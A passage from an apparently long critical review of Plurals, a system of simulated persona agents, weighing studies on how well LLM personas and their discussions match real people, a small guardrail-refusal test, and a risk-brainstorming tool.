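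Ashkinaze and colleagues defend their baselines by arguing that stronger methods, such as training a model further or showing it samples of good answers, might require examples a developer doesn't have. They also concede that beating a baseline doesn't make a system helpful in general. The concession is fair, but the defence doesn't apply to critics without personas, which need no examples.

The studies also contain surprisingly little deliberation. The ten simulated conservatives answered without reading one another's answers. The three critics in the other studies read the draft but not one another's comments. Agents replied to each other only in Study 2, which measured whether they sounded rational or emotional. So Studies 3 to 5 are evidence for consulting several simulated people before writing something, but not for having those people discuss it, even though the researchers present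 deliberation as what sets Plurals apart from earlier systems.

### Refusing tasks, and the dual-use objection

If people can use Plurals to find out what appeals to an audience, they can also use it to manipulate that audience. Ashkinaze and colleagues raise this objection and call it a dual-use problem, meaning that the technology can serve good or bad ends. Environmentalists would presumably welcome a better solar pitch for conservatives, but opponents of charter schools, who think the schools drain public funds, would be less happy that the same software can write a better charter school pitch for liberals.

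The researchers reply that this problem is common to many technologies, and that Moderators could act as guardrails by refusing harmful tasks. In Study 6, a first test of that idea, they gave two GPT-4o Moderators only one value each: avoiding environmental harm for one, and avoiding physical harm for the other. Each Moderator was to refuse a request only if it conflicted with its own value.

Three of the six requests asked for the strongest case that shoppers worried about the climate should nevertheless buy a gas-guzzling pickup truck, skip recycling, or choose products that can't be composted. The other three asked about the cognitive benefits of sleep deprivation, parkour tricks that would go viral on TikTok, and how nicotine enhances focus. Each Moderator judged each request 30 times, for a total of 360 decisions.

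| Moderator's value | Requests it should refuse | Requests it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid environmental harm | Refused 90 of 90 | Accepted 90 of 90 |
| Avoid physical harm | Refused 62 of 90 | Accepted 86 of 90 |

Overall, 328 of the 360 decisions (91 percent) were correct, but that figure combines a Moderator that made no errors with a fairly poor one. The physical-harm Moderator let through 28 of the 90 requests it should have refused (31 percent), which is a lot for a guardrail.

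Whether the Moderator should have refused is debatable here. How nicotine enhances focus is an ordinary pharmacology question, and a sensible person might answer it without expecting to hurt anyone. The environmental requests are much clearer because they explicitly ask for arguments for the harmful choice. Each request ran 30 times, and the number of errors is close to 30, so one ambiguous request could account for nearly all of them. The published results combine the three requests, so they don't show whether it did. Either way, 360 decisions about six requests are little evidence of how a Moderator would handle other requests.

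Study 6 doesn't test deliberation either, since each Moderator decided alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and leave it to future work to explore a simulated group that discusses whether to accept a request.

A more basic problem with using the study to answer the dual-use objection is that neither Moderator had any instruction about manipulation. It is encouraging that the environmental Moderator turned down three requests for persuasive arguments, but it did so because of what the arguments were for, and a dishonest pitch for solar panels would not conflict with its value.

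Moderators are also optional, and the user writes the Moderators' values. Moderators could work for an organisation that runs Plurals as a service, because it could put one in front of the system and prevent its users from removing it. But Plurals is open source, so a political consultant who wants to mislead voters can install it and not add a Moderator. The researchers are more convincing when they point out that the problem isn't unique to Plurals. The solar procedure amounts to ten short prompts and a summary, which anyone could paste into a chatbot.

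Warning the audience is another possible safeguard, and it doesn't depend on the sender's software. But *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that ads tailored to their readers kept an advantage even when readers knew about the tailoring.

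## Can simulated people and their discussions stand for real ones?

If three simulated residents object to a homeless shelter, a housing charity will want to know whether real residents would object too. The simulation can show this only if the profiles match the population and the model answers as people with those profiles do. If the charity also wants to know where a discussion among residents would lead, the Agents must change their answers because of what the others say. Plurals' survey weights help only with matching the profiles to the population, since a model still writes every answer.

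Ashkinaze and colleagues don't claim more than this. They based their ANES personas on work by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who found that such personas gave accurate answers compared with real ANES respondents. But they also cite studies in which personas failed, and say there is no systematic understanding of when personas work. In their view, a replacement for people would need very high fidelity, while a tool that helps somebody make a decision may need much less. This is reasonable, but users still need to know roughly how inaccurate the personas are.

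### Do personas answer as people do?

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) cite Plurals as an example of simulated deliberation in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, but they test the general approach with their own personas. They gave 640 Korean profiles to six models, including some from 2026, and had each persona choose between two positions on eight policy questions. They compared the answers with two national surveys.

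With GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of real people choosing it by an average of 31 percentage points. On housing, for example, 98 percent of personas preferred looser income limits for home loans to more help for young families buying new flats, while real people split 53 to 47. The average gap was 41 points without any persona, so the profiles helped, but four demographic facts worked as well as a full written biography.

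The real respondents had ranked options from longer lists, which the researchers reduced to two positions. The mismatch between personas and respondents was about the same when the personas answered the original questionnaire, so the change in format doesn't seem to explain it.

An error in the overall level would matter less if the personas got the differences between groups right. A charity could then learn that older residents are more worried than younger ones, even if the simulation exaggerates everyone's worry. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons in which one real group favoured a position more than another group did. The personas matched the direction of the difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10, which is no better than chance.

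The personas also differed too little from one another. On three environmental questions with eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46 to 47 percent of the time. Two real people who shared those traits did so 4 to 8 percent of the time. Ten Agents may therefore produce fewer different opinions than ten people would, despite the more varied wording in Study 1.

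Most of these tests were in Korean, but a smaller one with 256 American personas went no better, with an average gap of 33 points. On abortion, 97 percent of the personas chose the same position, compared with 61 percent of people in Pew Research Center surveys.

One result favours Plurals. The profiles in these tests didn't list a party, whereas ANES personas do. In a separate test about nuclear power, Jang and colleagues included each respondent's party. The six models then put groups in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, though their estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average. The researchers didn't test the same question with and without party, so the topic may explain some of the improvement. Still, ANES personas would probably do better than the Korean ones at telling groups apart on partisan questions.

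Knowing someone's party can also make a model too sure of everything else they think. Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well some of a person's opinions predict the others. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, measured it by comparing 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, on 52 attitudes. One of their measures is the share of all variation in opinion that falls along a single scale:

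$$\text{share} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_{52}}$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the variation along the scale that captures the most, $\lambda_2$ is the variation along the next, and so on. The share would be about 2 percent if the 52 opinions were unrelated and 100 percent if one scale determined them all.

The personas' opinions were substantially more constrained than those of real people. When Barrie and Cerina accounted for demographic traits, much more of that constraint disappeared for the personas than for real people, which suggests that the models infer opinions from demographics more strongly than they should. The personas also lacked much of the finer structure beyond the main scale. This is a problem for a simulated focus group because the most useful participant is often someone whose views don't fit together in the expected way, such as a conservative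 who likes solar panels but distrusts the companies that install them.

Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 2,882 respondents to ANES, the survey Plurals also uses, and asked how each had voted in 2024. GPT-4.1 was right 61.0 percent of the time. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 64.8 percent, and guessing Kamala Harris every time would have reached 53.2 percent. The profiles covered traits such as race, education and income but left out party and ideology, which would surely have helped. The regression also had an advantage because it was fitted to real votes, and GPT-4.1 was given none.

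Some of Li and Yao's other results are less impressive than they first look. Given personas with only race, age, sex and state, GPT-4.1 picked the right winner in eight of nine states. But it had 98.2 percent of Californians voting for Harris, who received 58.7 percent, so it got California's winner right while being wrong about nearly every Republican there. It also predicted people's views on childhood vaccines with 94 percent accuracy, but 90 percent of people gave the same answer to that question.

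Their results on what to put in a profile are more useful. When another model added invented details such as a career and an income to the census personas, GPT-4.1 got only five of the nine states right, and its predictions shifted towards the Democrats in every state. Plurals' interview feature also adds invented details, so there is reason to doubt that it makes ANES personas more accurate. Real details did improve accuracy in one test. Adding 30 more of each person's own survey answers, many about their health habits and beliefs, raised accuracy from 59 to 75 percent on whether modern medical treatments are worth their costs, a question that divided people almost evenly. This test used only 100 people, but it suggests that somebody simulating residents near a shelter should find out what some of them think about shelters before adding to their biographies.

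### Do agents change their minds because of each other?

Jang and colleagues also had their personas debate in groups of six, with three agents on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and could see everything said so far. After each round, the agents privately chose a position again. Over the three rounds, 35 to 50 percent of the agents changed sides, and most groups went from an even split to a clear majority.

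Most of this movement came from the model drifting towards an answer it would have reached alone, rather than from persuasion. The researchers tested this with a control they call a sealed monologue, in which the same agents spoke the same number of times but each saw only its own earlier turns. With five of the six models, the groups ended in nearly the same place as they had after discussion. On environmental priorities, for instance, an average of 5.7 of the six GPT-6-sol agents ended up favouring environmental protection over growth, whether or not they could see one another's turns.

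The other agents did have some influence. When Jang and colleagues compared individual rooms, the difference between a debate and a monologue was about a third of an agent larger than the difference between two runs of the same monologue. The effect was largest on the one question that had already divided the personas. When the first prompt included a line restating an agent's starting position, almost no GPT-6-sol agents changed sides, compared with about half without it. So whether a simulated person is open-minded or stubborn can depend on one line that the user may not have thought about.

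A reader can't see the problem in the transcript. Two other models rated the discussions for respect, concern for the common good, and how well speakers justified their views, and the monologues scored at least as high as the debates on all three. The ratings are rough, since two human raters agreed only weakly with each other about justification, but they are no evidence that a thoughtful-sounding discussion has changed anybody's mind.

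Jang and colleagues then compared a simulated deliberation with a real one. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built 498 agents for each model from the records of real survey respondents, gave them short summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, excluding anyone undecided.

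| Group | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting them. All six models named the panel's actual recommendation when asked directly, so they didn't lack information about the case. Sealed monologues again ended close to the debates, within 9 points.

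Although the figure for the real panel held steady, many of its members changed their views. At the start, 35.8 percent were undecided, and by the end only 3.3 percent were. The real members also had three days with experts and moderators, while the agents had two short summaries and three rounds of a few sentences each. The rerun is therefore a hard test of a thin simulation, and a richer one might do better. But most users would run a thin one, because the method's appeal is that it's quick and cheap.

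The researchers also showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only how its source was labeled. With GPT-6-sol, 74.5 percent switched sides when the argument had no label, 33.5 percent when it was attributed to an expert, 18.1 percent when it was attributed to another participant, and 92.6 percent when it was presented as the agent's own last turn. The names that Agents in a Plurals Graph now see could therefore affect how much an answer influences them.

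Jang and colleagues didn't test Plurals' combination instructions. Their agents only had to continue the discussion and state a view, whereas a Plurals user can tell Agents to critique one another or build on what they read. Such instructions probably make Agents respond to each other more. But if Agents using the jury template reach the unanimous decision it requires, they may be following the instruction rather than being persuaded. A sealed monologue would help distinguish these explanations, and a Plurals user should be able to run one using a Chain with one Agent and several cycles.

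### A difference in kind?

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, goes further and argues that simulated democratic deliberation differs from real deliberation "not in fidelity but in kind". On this view, a better model or a longer persona won't make the simulation a good approximation, because it lacks what makes deliberation valuable, which is people with really different perspectives working out how their reasons bear on a decision.

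Flechtner's main evidence comes from 1,980 runs in which five agents took up one of twelve topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. In about a third of the runs the agents only answered the survey twice, for comparison, and in the rest they deliberated in between. The survey had agents rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. Flechtner scored each group with the Deliberative Reason Index, or DRI, which political scientists developed for real assemblies:

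$$\mathrm{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{i<j}\left|r^{C}_{ij} - r^{P}_{ij}\right|$$

For each pair of participants, $r^{C}_{ij}$ is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, $r^{P}_{ij}$ is the correlation between their policy rankings, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. Two people who correlate at 0.8 on the considerations and 0.7 on the policies score 0.8. If their correlation on the policies is only 0.2, they score −0.2, because they share their reasons but draw different conclusions from them. People who disagree about both the considerations and the policies can still score well, so the index doesn't reward consensus itself.

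Real assemblies gained 0.099 on average by deliberating. The agents gained about 0.029 even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate well, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that gain includes zero. They also started with only about a third of the human groups' diversity, which is unsurprising because the agents in these runs had no personas.

A smaller pilot of 60 deliberations did use personas, which Flechtner built from the opinions of real assembly members rather than their demographics. These agents started out more diverse than people, but their DRI still didn't improve. They came to agree more about the considerations, but their agreement about the policies didn't increase. In the real assemblies, agreement rose on both, and it rose more on the policies.

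The pilot is relevant to Plurals because it suggests that adding varied personas isn't enough to produce deliberation. But it covered only three topics and two models, and its simulated groups didn't reflect how common each opinion was in the real ones. Flechtner sorted each assembly's members into five clusters by opinion and gave each cluster one agent, whatever its size. On one topic, a cluster containing only one of the 29 members supplied a fifth of the agents. This may be why the simulated groups were more diverse than the real ones, and it could also have made agreement harder to reach.

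So the evidence shows that simulated deliberation differs greatly from human deliberation, but not that it differs in kind. Flechtner allows that other training or prompting might change the results, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the difference is one of kind. A better argument for that claim doesn't depend on measurement. Residents near a shelter are consulted partly because they will have to live with it and have a right to be heard, and even a perfect prediction of what they would say wouldn't satisfy that right.

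### Looking for ideas instead of opinions

Many uses don't require the Agents to represent anyone. If a simulated parent points out a danger in a product, the designers can judge for themselves whether it is real, and it doesn't matter what share of actual parents would have mentioned it.

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a tool of this sort, built on Plurals at Nokia Bell Labs. The tool starts with a few roles, such as developer and regulator, and asks a model who else the product affects. It repeats the question for each new role, then links the roles in a network. Agents playing these roles suggest risks while reading their neighbours' suggestions, and the tool ranks the risks by how central the Agents that raised them are in the network.

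The researchers tried the new tool on a companion chatbot. They scored the output on a five-point scale that combined qualities such as plausibility and severity. A single model scored 3.29, a flat Plurals group scored 3.72, and the best version of the new tool scored 4.05. That version used a small-world network, which has tight clusters of related roles and a few links between clusters.

Other results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the choice of roles mattered more than the network, to which they attribute much of the gain. With only the five starting roles, the same kind of network and the same ranking scored 3.26, slightly below the single model. With the expanded list of roles, a randomly connected network scored 3.90. Expanding the list therefore added about 0.8 points, and connecting the roles in a small-world network instead of at random added about 0.15. The researchers report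 no significance tests, so the smaller difference could be noise.

The scoring method is also a poor fit for a tool meant to find risks that people miss. Human experts had rated 244 risks from workshops with AI practitioners. Zhou and colleagues matched the systems' suggestions to that list and used the ratings of the 108 human risks that had a match, so a suggestion that none of the practitioners had thought of received no score, however good it was.

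A trial with people avoids this problem. Forty young, mostly non-Western chatbot users worked in eleven teams to brainstorm the consequences of a companion chatbot, then the consequences of those, and so on for three levels. Five teams first read a list of risks from the practitioners, and the other six first read a list from the tool. The teams with the tool's list came up with 21.1 risks on average, and the others with 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate risks, so the whole difference came from the later levels.

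This result is encouraging but limited support for using simulated groups as a source of ideas. Zhou and colleagues counted the risks the teams listed but didn't rate their quality, and they again report no significance tests. No team received a list from a single model, so the trial can't show whether the network of Agents helped more than one model would have.

Jang and colleagues also think that finding arguments is the more promising use. Over three rounds, their GPT-6-sol agents went from giving 2.3 distinct reasons each to giving 4.1, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides. The researchers had no record of the arguments real people make on these questions, so they couldn't check for missing ones. A user can't check for them either. An objection from a simulated resident is worth considering, but if no simulated resident objects, the charity has learned very little about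 whether real residents will.

### Replacing people, and false empathy

A tool intended for brainstorming can still end up replacing people, because it's cheaper than recruiting them. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reply that replacement isn't their aim. Zhou and colleagues are stricter about their own tool, writing that nobody should submit its output to an auditor or regulator in place of evidence from the people affected. This rule is more useful than a statement of intent, because organisations then know what they may not do with the output.

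Ashkinaze and colleagues also discuss false empathy, an objection they take from design research. Simulating what it's like to belong to a group can make designers feel that they understand its members. They may then give less authority to what those members say about their own lives, or treat the members as a spectacle. The researchers answer that Plurals focuses on exchanges between Agents rather than static portraits, and that deliberation already involves treating each perspective as partial. This answer isn't very convincing, because exchanges between inaccurate portraits don't make them more accurate, and a lively discussion may give designers even more confidence in them.

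Personas can also be stereotypes. *A Tale of Two Identities*, an audit of 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o and two other models of its time, found that the models overemphasized race and overused culturally coded language compared with human writers. ANES personas avoid part of this problem because their traits come from a survey, but the life stories from Plurals' interview feature are more likely to have it.

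Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that misrepresentation is a harm, but argue that it has to be weighed against the alternative, which may be that nobody considers the perspective at all. That is a good argument for someone drafting a proposal with no budget for a focus group, but a bad one for the chief executive with the work-from-home policy, who can email the employees and ask them.
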